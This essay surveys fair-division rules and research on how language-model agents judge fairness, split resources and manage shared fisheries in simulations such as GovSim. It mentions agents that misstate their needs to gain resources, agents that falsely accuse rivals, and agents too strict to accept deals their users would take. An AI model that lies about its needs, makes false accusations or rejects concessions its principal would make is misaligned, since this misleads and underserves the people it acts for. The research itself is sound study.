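Most of these rules depend on what agents say about themselves, and agents may lie. In the twelve-hour example, A could claim to finish four reports per hour and receive all twelve hours under greatest total. Under equal welfare, an agent gains by understating its speed. If B claimed to finish only one report per hour, its share would rise from three hours to six. Neither lie would change the division under equal hours.

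Users of real clusters misrepresent their needs to get more resources. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for two kinds of work, the quota for one kind was too low, so users disguised that work as the other kind.

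Under dominant resource fairness, an agent cannot gain by lying about what its tasks need. If B claims 4 processors per task, it still receives 6 processors but only 1.5 GB of memory, so it can run 1.5 tasks instead of the 2 it could have run by reporting honestly. If it claims 2 GB per task, it receives memory it cannot use and still runs 2 tasks.

Ghodsi and colleagues compare dominant resource fairness with a market in which every agent starts with an equal income. Suppose A and B each have 90 tokens, and prices are set so that together they buy all of both resources. A processor then costs 18 tokens and a gigabyte costs 1. A's tasks cost 22 tokens each, so it runs about 4.1 of them. B's cost 55, so it runs about 1.6 and holds 55% of the processors. The market allocates all the memory, whereas dominant resource fairness left 4 GB unused.

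Now B claims to need 2 GB per task. The extra demand raises the price of memory to 2.5 tokens, which leaves less money for processors, and their price falls to 15. B needs mostly processors, so it benefits. It now holds 60% of them and runs 1.8 tasks, while A drops to 3.6. The lie works because B is one of only two buyers and can move the prices. In a market with thousands of buyers, a single false claim would hardly change them.

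An agent can also pose as several users. If B registers as two users under dominant resource fairness, its two accounts together run 2.4 tasks and A runs only 1.8. A person would need an accomplice to do this, but software is easy to copy. Designers therefore have to assign shares to people or organisations and check who is behind each agent.

### Equal budgets and unequal agents

In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a market with equal incomes as a model of justice. He imagined castaways on a desert island who receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on the island. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes how the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again. Nobody then prefers another person's bundle to their own, so the result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test. Everyone had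 the same budget and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred another bundle could have bought it.

Dworkin wanted a distribution to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains that people may end up with different amounts because they chose to save more or do more profitable work, but not because they started with fewer advantages. A castaway who spends every clamshell on a vineyard has no complaint against one who bought a potato field, but a castaway born blind might. Dworkin proposed adding a form of insurance against such disadvantages. Course notes from Pomona College object that an average policy might not pay enough to meet a disabled person's needs, in which case equal budgets would again leave need unmet.

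*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the auction to AI. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and the user's agent would bid for computing power, access to data, specialised tools and priority in the queue. Bids should reflect how much each user wants something, and large ones might need the user's approval. The envy test would cover the resources and any unspent currency. Tomašev and colleagues hope that equal budgets would offset the advantage of people with more capable agents. They cite a study in which stronger AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

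They also raise the main objection to their proposal, that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or do more with what they buy. How much clever bidding helps depends partly on the auction's design. If agents negotiate prices individually, a weak agent may pay 20 tokens for an hour that a stronger one gets for 10, so equal budgets buy unequal shares. A single price for everyone prevents this, although a strong agent could still be better at predicting its user's needs or at moving the price with false claims.

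Differences in how well agents use a resource are harder to deal with, as the twelve-hour example shows. With equal budgets, A and B buy six hours each, and B finishes 18 reports while A finishes 6. The auction passes the envy test because A does not prefer B's six hours to its own. But A's user may well envy B's software, which was not part of the auction.

Philosophers have had the same argument about human talent. Dworkin excluded people's labour from the auction because talented people would otherwise have to spend their budgets buying back their own time and could become enslaved by their abilities. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) replies that this departure from the envy test leaves an inequality between the talented and the untalented that an egalitarian cannot justify.

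Tomašev and colleagues also do not auction the agents themselves, but Dworkin's reason for excluding talent is much weaker here because selling access to a better model does not require anyone to give up their own time. A community that runs its own market could also supply every user with the same model, though that would not help if users bring agents from outside or if some people have no agent. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the auction counts only participants' preferences and that other people would need additional protection.

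The organisers could instead give weaker agents larger budgets. If A receives three tokens for every one of B's, A buys nine hours and B buys three, and each finishes nine reports. This is the equal-welfare split again, and it rewards the same deception, since B could double its share by slowing to A's speed whenever somebody measured its work.

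## Do AI models judge and divide as people think fair?

A developer can write any of these rules into an agent's code, but many users will ask a language model to divide something fairly and leave the meaning of "fairly" to the model. Researchers have compared models with people both as recipients who judge their own share and as outsiders who divide things among others.

### Judging one's own share

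Han and colleagues gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier survey. In each question, four pirates have divided ten items of treasure, and the participant is one of the pirates. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket together worth $73 and has to say whether this share is acceptable. The share is 31% of the total, so it is proportional. Each person answered ten questions, and each model answered all 1,500 in matching sequences.

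The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time, and more capable models did no better. Phi-4, a small open model, scored highest at 67.4%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the main models tested, scored 60.9%. Models and people agreed most on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed most with each other.

These scores are hard to interpret because people disagree. Suppose 70% of people would accept a certain share. A model that always accepts it will match 70% of their answers. A model that accepts it at random 70% of the time reflects the group's split more accurately, but will match only 58% of individual answers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model can therefore score higher by always giving the most common answer than by reflecting how people's answers vary.

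Han and colleagues saw this happen when they fine-tuned two models (trained them further) on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on questions about whether a share was acceptable, but by imitating the most common answer rather than separating fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about swapping shares fell by more than 40%. Han and colleagues think the dataset was too small. More data might help, but only if training also rewards a model for reproducing the spread of opinion.

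Most models accepted divisions less often than people did. One comparison used shares that were proportional or met a somewhat weaker standard. When participants could see only their own share, people accepted 80% of these and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33%. When they could also see the other pirates' shares, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 19%, probably because it could now see bundles it would have preferred. However, most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did.

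The size of this gap depends on the question. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 30%. When they asked whether the participant would rather swap with another pirate, people kept their share 31% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 26%. So people were much less satisfied with their share when the question invited a comparison, while the model's rate was low for both questions.

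In their written reasoning, three other models used different criteria depending on the question. When they saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A designer who words a task as an offer to trade may therefore unintentionally change the agent's standard of fairness.

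In one version, participants also saw how the other pirates valued the shares. People made fewer than half of the available swaps that would have left both sides at least as well off, while every model made more than 80% of them. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Han and colleagues interpret these swaps as concern for others. Some may have been mistakes, since people who overlook a swap that helps both sides could also misjudge one that hurts them. But if the generosity is real, an agent negotiating for a generous person will refuse concessions that the person would have made.

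Han and colleagues argue that a strict fairness standard is not a safer choice for an agent. When items cannot be split, an exactly fair division often doesn't exist, and an agent that insists on one may reject a deal that its user would have accepted. The people in the survey came mostly from the United States and Canada, so it is unknown how often this would happen elsewhere.

### Dividing things among others

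Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to find the fairest way to divide a few items among a few people. They used ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to human participants in 2007. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each criterion, and one answer can meet several. "Equal welfare" means the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

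| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal welfare | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Maximin | 34.4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Envy-free | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 38.6 | 25.8 |
| Greatest total | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 36.2 |
| Pareto optimal | 45.8 | 68.7 | 54.1 | 39.7 | 71.0 |

The models differed from people most on equal welfare. Many people evidently aimed for it, since a divider will seldom reach it by accident. Usually only one division of the items makes welfare as equal as possible, while several may be envy-free.

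Money makes equality easier to reach, because it can fill small gaps. In one problem, three people share three items and 5 units of money. They value the items as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets item 1, B gets item 2 and C gets item 3, their gains are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to B brings everyone to 45, and 55.1% of people chose this division. But C still envies A, because C values item 1 at 50. Removing that envy requires giving the money to C instead, which leaves C with 50 and B with 40. Only 12.7% of people chose this. GPT-4o found the equal division in 8% of its attempts and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never found it.

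One reason is that the models, as their explanations show, often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly. This tends to produce a high total and sometimes an envy-free division, but equalising gains requires comparing whole divisions.

Hosseini and Khanna therefore also let the models choose from a menu of the divisions that people had proposed most often. GPT-4o now picked the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70% of its answers to four of them. These two models seem to have favoured equality but failed to work out an equal division themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still picked the equal division less than 2% of the time, so errors in arithmetic cannot explain their choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro most often picked the division with the greatest total.

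All four models date from 2024. Newer models are far better at this kind of search, so they probably have less trouble constructing an equal division, but we can't infer from this which division they would prefer. A designer can also avoid the problem by having ordinary software list the candidate divisions and letting the model or the people concerned choose among them.

Simply telling a model what to care about worked poorly. When Hosseini and Khanna described the model as someone who cares about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division in about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that it works better to state the criterion as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness". Otherwise the model mixes the criterion with its own ideas of what is fair.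 Those ideas resembled the ones in the table: several leading models instructed to be fair tended to raise the group's total welfare more than they equalised welfare among its members.

### Equal amounts as a shortcut

Models that seldom equalise welfare may still split a resource into equal amounts, especially when they know little about what the other side needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular mixes of these resources. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If the orders exceeded the supply, neither agent earned anything.

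If two agents split ten units of wood equally when one's project needs seven and the other's needs three, the larger project goes unfinished. Yao and colleagues call an equal split "perfunctory fairness" when it goes with a worse joint result than the agents could have reached. In 2,880 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, agents asked for equal amounts of a resource 12.5% of the time. The joint result fell short of the best available in 48.8% of these rounds, or 6.1% of all rounds. Equal requests were most common with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (15.9% of rounds) and least common with GPT-5 mini (10.7%).

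Averaged across all pairings and levels of conflict, about 48% of rounds fell short of the best joint result, so rounds with equal splits were hardly worse than the rest. This gives little reason to think that equal splitting caused the losses. An equal split at least makes it easy to avoid ordering too much.

There is better evidence that the agents split resources equally instead of finding out what each side needed. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models both sides' projects in advance, perfunctory fairness fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. But the share of rounds with the best joint result did not rise (it went from 52.9% to 50.0%), because the agents still failed to coordinate in other ways.

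### Agents behind a veil of ignorance

The studies so far test single judgments or pairs of agents, but people often settle questions of fairness by discussing them in a group. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He thought they would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with 34 groups of five students. Each group had to agree on a principle for distributing income before a random draw gave each student an income class and a matching payment. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, or the average with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality.

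In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. The table shows how many groups settled on each principle. The main AI groups ran on Gemini 2.5 models. Other groups ran on three Chinese models, including one from DeepSeek, or on three American ones, including two from xAI.

| | Students | Gemini 2.5 | Chinese models | Other US models |
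|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with limited inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The Gemini groups chose as the student groups did, but with less disagreement. The Chinese models chose Rawls's principle in 14 of 33 groups, compared with one of the 34 student groups. There were only three models on each side, so this may reflect the particular models more than their countries of origin.

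The agents' decisions also varied with the language of their instructions, even though the choice they faced was the same. Groups chose the students' favourite principle 30 times out of 34 when instructed in English, 27 times in Mandarin and only 17 times in Spanish. Those instructed in Spanish failed to agree 15 times. An organisation that let such a group decide how to share out a budget could therefore get a different principle by translating the prompt.

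The agents also had much less at stake. The amount of real money students took home varied, while for the agents only a balance recorded in their prompts changed. Rawls's argument depends on people's reluctance to risk being poor, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a language model.

### What would a match with people prove?

A future model that gave the same answers as people in all these experiments would have learned what people think is fair. But Deck and colleagues warn against treating agreement with a human consensus as proof of ethical adequacy, because how people judge doesn't settle how they ought to judge. For example, if most residents of a town believe that newcomers deserve smaller shares, a model that agrees with them reflects local opinion accurately but may still be unjust.

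Human answers also change with the question. People in the pirate survey were satisfied 73% of the time under one question and 31% under another, and a model could match them only by copying the inconsistency. A model can sometimes improve on human choices by accepting a swap that many people would pass up, even though both sides would gain by their own valuations.

Even so, human judgments matter for how an agent should act, whether or not they are correct. An agent that negotiates for one person should generally accept what that person would accept, so its judgments should be compared with that person's rather than with the average of 150 strangers. An agent that divides things for a group needs a result that the group will accept, and a large mismatch with human judgments suggests that people will object.

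### A rule that won a vote

A designer could also let people vote on the results, instead of copying judgments about fairness. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, before language models became common. Four players received coins in each round, and one often received more than the others. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

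Suppose the rich player pays in 5 of 10 coins and the other three pay in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. The learned rule resembled the last one in the table, except that it returned almost nothing to anyone who paid in less than about half of their coins.

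New groups of people then played under the learned rule and a rival, and voted on which to use for a final, paid game. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment in proportion to the coins each player paid in, and 54.5% against payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player paid in. When inequality was greatest, with 10 coins for one player and 2 for each of the others, it had no reliable lead over this last rival and won only 162 of 372 votes. The learned rule also won more than 60% of votes against human referees who had trained for up to an hour and earned money for each vote.

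These votes deserve some weight because the players had experienced both rules and had real money at stake. The chance that a rule was used in the final game equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had no reason to vote tactically. The researchers also didn't have to decide for everyone else what counts as fair. They still chose the rival rules, though, and a rule that beats three rivals might lose to one they didn't test.

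But Koster and colleagues describe the players' voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". They asked players separately which referee was fairer and which would leave them better off, and the answer about personal gain predicted the vote far better than the answer about fairness.

When voters follow their own interests, a majority can vote itself a larger share at a minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but think it less acute in their game because the poorer players were the majority. The rich player was protected instead by the power to stop contributing. The researchers trained another rule on simulated players who simply maximised their own earnings, and when endowments were unequal it paid mostly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost, and the rule was less popular than the one trained on human behaviour.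 So the game protected a minority whose money the others needed. A minority player with nothing to contribute would have had neither the votes nor this leverage. The frail care home resident, whose help nobody needs to enforce the home's norms, is in a similar position.

In Koster and colleagues' game, each player kept the same endowment throughout and knew it when voting. The vote would be better evidence of what players think is fair if they cast it before learning how many coins they would receive, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did before learning their incomes. Players could still vote selfishly, but they would have to consider every position they might end up in.

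## Can a group of agents keep a shared resource from running out?

The rules described so far divide an amount that is already set. With a common-pool resource, how much a group takes now determines how much it can divide later, so even a split that everyone accepts can deplete the resource and harm the whole group.

### The arithmetic of a lake

Most experiments on this problem use some version of a fishing game. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch what they like, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's capacity. If S is the stock at the start of the month, H the total catch and C the capacity, then

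next month's stock = min(C, 2(S − H)).

The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, from a full lake indefinitely. Over twelve months, each agent gets 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, the game ends and each agent gets only 20 tons.

Even so, each agent has a reason to take more than 10 tons. Suppose one takes 15. The lake then starts the next month with 90 tons, and the group must cut its catch to 40 for the lake to refill. If they share the cut equally, each agent loses 2 tons, which leaves the overfisher 3 tons ahead and each of the other four 2 tons behind.

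If the group carries on catching 50 tons a month, the stock falls to 90 tons, then 80, 60 and 20, and the lake is empty in the fifth month. With a limit of 45 tons, the same 5 extra tons would bring the catch to only 50, and the lake would refill. So a group that sets its limit somewhat below the maximum is not necessarily being wasteful.

Some lakes are too small to feed everyone who depends on them. Suppose each of five agents needs 7 tons of fish a month to survive, or 35 tons in total. A lake with a capacity of 100 tons can sustain a monthly catch of 50, which is 15 more than they need. A lake with a capacity of 56 can sustain only 28, which is exactly enough for four. If the five share 28 tons equally, each gets 5.6 and they all starve. If they take the 35 they need, the stock falls from 56 to 42 and then to 14, and they starve in the third month. No way of dividing the catch from this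 smaller lake will keep all five alive without savings or another source of food.

### What Ostrom found

The tragedy of the commons, as *Sustainability is possible despite greed* describes it, is that each person wants to take more of a shared resource even though the whole population would benefit if everyone held back. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that many communities had avoided this outcome for generations without selling the resource or handing it to the state. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

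- clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions;
- a say for users in changing the rules;
- monitors who answer to the users;
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences;
- cheap, quick ways to settle disputes;
- outside authorities that let the users organise themselves;
- for large systems, several layers of organisation, with small groups nested inside bigger ones.

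The fishery shows why monitoring and mild early penalties go together. A group that notices overfishing after one month can repair the damage by giving up 2 tons each, so it doesn't need to ruin the offender. By the fourth month, the lake is down to 60 tons, and the group would have to cut its catch to 10 tons to refill the lake at once.

Ostrom's features describe communities that lasted but do not guarantee that others will. They also took people a long time to develop. Researchers have since asked to what extent language models can develop them in a few simulated months.

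### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned the fishing game into a test called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The group survives if the fish stock doesn't fall below 5 tons for twelve months. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

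GPT-4o did best of fifteen models, but its groups survived in only 8 of 15 runs. Smaller models usually used up the shared resource in the first month. When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents from talking, the four strongest models overused the resource by 22% more. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although some groups persuaded the newcomer to take less.

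Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But that amount was the sustainable limit, already worked out for that month, so the improvement may have come more from giving agents the number than from moral reasoning. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

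*Kant-Q* (2026) builds the same moral question into a learning algorithm. Its agents are simple reinforcement learners, not language models, and the algorithm learns a single action for all of them. In GovSim's fishery, each agent catches the full 120 tons. The game is evidently easy when each agent can count on the others to act as it does, and hard for separate agents because they can't.

Newer language models appear to do much better, but the games have changed too. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four equal agents draw on a shared pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Groups running on GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and two other models survived every time, and only o4-mini's groups sometimes failed. Since even GPT-4o's groups never failed, this game must be easier than GovSim. One reason is that agents also score points for what they leave in the pool. An agent that takes $3 gains 1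 point but loses 0.75 of a point from its share of the remaining pool, whereas a fish left in GovSim's lake is worth nothing until the next month.

Other changes make the game harder. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, used eight agents and multiplied the remaining stock by a random factor between 1 (no regrowth) and 3. GPT-4o groups without a leader never lasted all six rounds. When agents could elect a leader each round to propose a policy, but not enforce it, 63% of groups survived.

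Groups with a permanent leader whose prompt favoured the group's interests did better than groups that held elections, surviving 90% of the time and sharing the catch more equally. Groups with a permanent, competitive leader never survived. Elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader. Some of the benefit of elections may also have come from the candidates, since the researchers gave several of them public-spirited personalities that no agent in the leaderless groups had.

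### Hundreds of agents that cannot talk

An agent that overfishes bears a fifth of the damage in a group of five and would bear a sixty-fourth in a group of 64, so larger groups should find restraint harder.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this by prompting three fairly small models to write strategies in advance and turn them into programs. They requested some strategies that served the group and others that served the individual agent. In each round, a program chose between a restrained harvest and one twice as large, using only the remaining stock and the number of agents that had shown restraint in the previous round as inputs.

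A large group of agents can keep a shared resource healthy if its members stay public-spirited. When every program in a group came from a public-spirited prompt, programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini kept the resource healthy even in groups of 256, but programs written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite achieved only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could switch to the model and attitude of a user who was earning more. On a scale from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best, groups of four ended up at 91% and groups of 64 at 15%. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited users by chance. If half of all users are public-spirited, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only such users, and their high earnings will attract imitators. A random group of 64 will almost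 never be without selfish users, who earn more than the public-spirited users in the same group.

These agents could not talk, recognise each other or punish anyone, so the experiment shows what happens when agents lack nearly everything Ostrom's communities relied on. Willis and colleagues mention a real case of such conditions, in which programs collecting training data for AI companies competed so aggressively that they knocked some small code-hosting websites offline.

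### Voting on a limit

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) added some of these missing institutions to a fishery. The agents had to find out by fishing how effort turned into earnings. They could pay to punish one another, adjust their behaviour after seeing how others had fared, and propose and vote on a norm for the whole group. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

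Groups that could neither learn from each other's results nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from others lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1, or 38.2 if they started out selfish. Learning from successful neighbours does little good when the most successful neighbour is the one overfishing. Selfish strategies spread the same way among Willis and colleagues' users. A vote gives everyone the same limit at the same time.

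The benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models in this comparison. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic starved because they caught too little when fish were plentiful.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed soon after they switched punishment off, but their agents were simple and followed fixed rules. Language models might keep cooperating even without punishment, or they might stop sooner.

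### Laws written as code

The limits in these experiments were only stated in words, so an agent could ignore them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents laws that software enforces. In this version of GovSim, five agents each need 7 tons of fish a round. They can propose short programs that limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. The software first tries each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters the result. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

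Rehm ran eight models five times each in three lakes. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. A run counts as a success even if the group expelled some members.

| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

In the rich lake, laws turned 12 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. This result is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211), though it would be fairly strong evidence if it were the only one. In the middle lake, the early rounds produced just enough surplus to feed everyone later, but only two groups in 40 saved enough to get through, with or without laws.

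In the poorest lake, agents often proposed expelling someone but would not vote for it. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview. Voters passed 1.6% of these, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Many of the expulsion proposals would also have removed more members than necessary. A full lake with a capacity of 56 can feed four agents, but 91 of the 118 such proposals in the poorest lake would have removed at least two members.

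Rehm then took one expulsion law from a run and varied what voters saw. When the law took effect immediately and the preview named the victim, agents voted for it 8.3% of the time. When the same law delayed the expulsion to a later round, the preview showed no effects, and support rose to 54.7%. Two-thirds of these voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced support to 32.6%. Timing seems to matter more than the name, because support for an immediate expulsion was only 15.0% even when the preview showed that one agent would be expelled but not which one.

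One added sentence could change the votes even more. In the poorest lake, agents approved their own expulsion 91% of the time after reading a note about duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. A note saying that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning reduced support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note saying that the expelled agent would die reduced it by only 10. These answers do not seem to reflect a settled view about sacrifice. Whoever words the ballot can strongly influence the result, so a system that lets agents vote on laws should at least show what a law could do later, and to whom.

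The agents may not have been wrong to reject expulsion. Rehm treats these votes as the main obstacle to survival, and the group could have prevented some deaths by acting early. But a group may reasonably refuse to expel a member who has done nothing wrong, especially if there is another way to survive.

When Rehm gave the group a common fund of 100 units at the start, the success rate in the poorest lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The groups still had to pass a law to distribute the money. Letting the models reason for longer produced the same success rate, but all eleven successful groups survived by losing members. Allowing one agent to pass laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15.0%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

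The treasury result also shows that these agents managed poorly. With a full lake and a capacity of 56, the five agents fall 7 tons short each round, or 84 tons over twelve rounds. The treasury could have covered the whole shortfall, yet 29 of the 40 groups failed. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones might plan better.

### Rewarding agents for helping the worst-off

Expulsion sacrifices one member so that the others can survive. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) tried to build the opposite tendency into agents that learn by trial and error. Agents that learn norms only by copying existing behaviour may copy its unfairness too. The method, RAWL·E, therefore adds a maximin term to the agents' rewards, which favours helping whoever is worst off.

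Four agents look for berries, which they can eat or throw to each other. An agent's well-being is the number of time steps it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. After each action, a RAWL·E agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 if the lowest well-being in the group rose, loses 0.4 if it could have raised that level but didn't, and otherwise receives nothing extra. In one scenario, each agent can gather berries only in its own garden plot, and some plots produce more than others.

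The RAWL·E agents learned to throw berries to neighbours who were doing badly. In the garden scenario, the average well-being of the worst-off agent rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and the group's total well-being also rose, from 51.5 to 59.8. The number of berries eaten by the agent who ate least rose from 3.79 to 4.50, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The maximin term may not be the only cause of the improvement. To keep total rewards comparable, Woodgate and colleagues lowered the RAWL·E agents' reward for gathering or eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5. That change alone makes throwing relatively more attractive. A comparison group with the lower rewards and no maximin term would show how much of the improvement comes from the maximin term.

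The experiment also provides little evidence about depletion, because a new berry grows whenever an agent eats one. In a fishery, a maximin agent could do harm if it looked only one step ahead. Giving a hungry neighbour extra fish raises the lowest well-being today, but if this reduces next year's stock, everyone may be worse off later. The agent would need to apply the rule to the whole future, which requires a good forecast of the fish stock. It also needs to know how well everyone is doing. In the berry game it can see this, but in most real groups it would have to rely on what others tell it.

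### An allocator for human players

An AI system could also manage a shared resource for people, who may stop cooperating if they dislike how it does so. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work on a redistribution rule that won players' votes. This time the resource could run out, and the researchers trained an AI system to allocate it so as to maximise what players earned over the whole game.

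Four people share a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, an allocator gives each player some of the pool. Players keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40%. If the allocator hands out all 200 units, the players must return about 143 to refill the pool and can keep the other 57. Anyone who keeps more does better in that round at the others' expense.

Simple rules for dividing the resource worked poorly. When everyone received equal shares, players could keep everything and lose nothing relative to the others, and only 5% of games lasted 40 rounds. When shares were proportional to what each player had just returned, 60% of games lasted that long, but none with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so had nothing to return and could never rejoin. An equal mix of the two rules kept all four players taking part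 in 30% of games.

As in the earlier work, the learned allocator was trained on simulated players. With real players, 65% of its games lasted, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. The allocator cut off people who kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low. These short exclusions resemble the graduated penalties in Ostrom's communities more than the permanent expulsions in Rehm's game.

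The researchers then wrote a simple rule that worked much like the learned allocator. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 190 units the weight is about 0.32, and at 150 it is almost zero, so players get back nearly in proportion to what they returned. In a direct comparison, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned allocator, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained allocator, but their earnings were again less equal than under the rule.

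Players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand than the retrained allocator, and preferred to play with it again. The comparison gave the simple rule an advantage, because the researchers explained how it worked but told players only the retrained allocator's goal. Still, a rule that depends on people's cooperation benefits from being easy to explain. A community could use AI to discover a good rule, then adopt a version its members can check for themselves.

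These results come from real people playing for money, so they are stronger evidence about human groups than any simulation with language models. However, all the players lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. They also could not take more than the allocator gave them, whereas a fishing crew can exceed its quota by fishing at night.

### What the games leave out

Monitoring takes no effort in most of these games because the software reports every catch accurately. In a real fishery, somebody has to count the fish, and if agents rely on each other's reports, some may falsely accuse their rivals, as Ye and Steinhardt found in other competitive settings.

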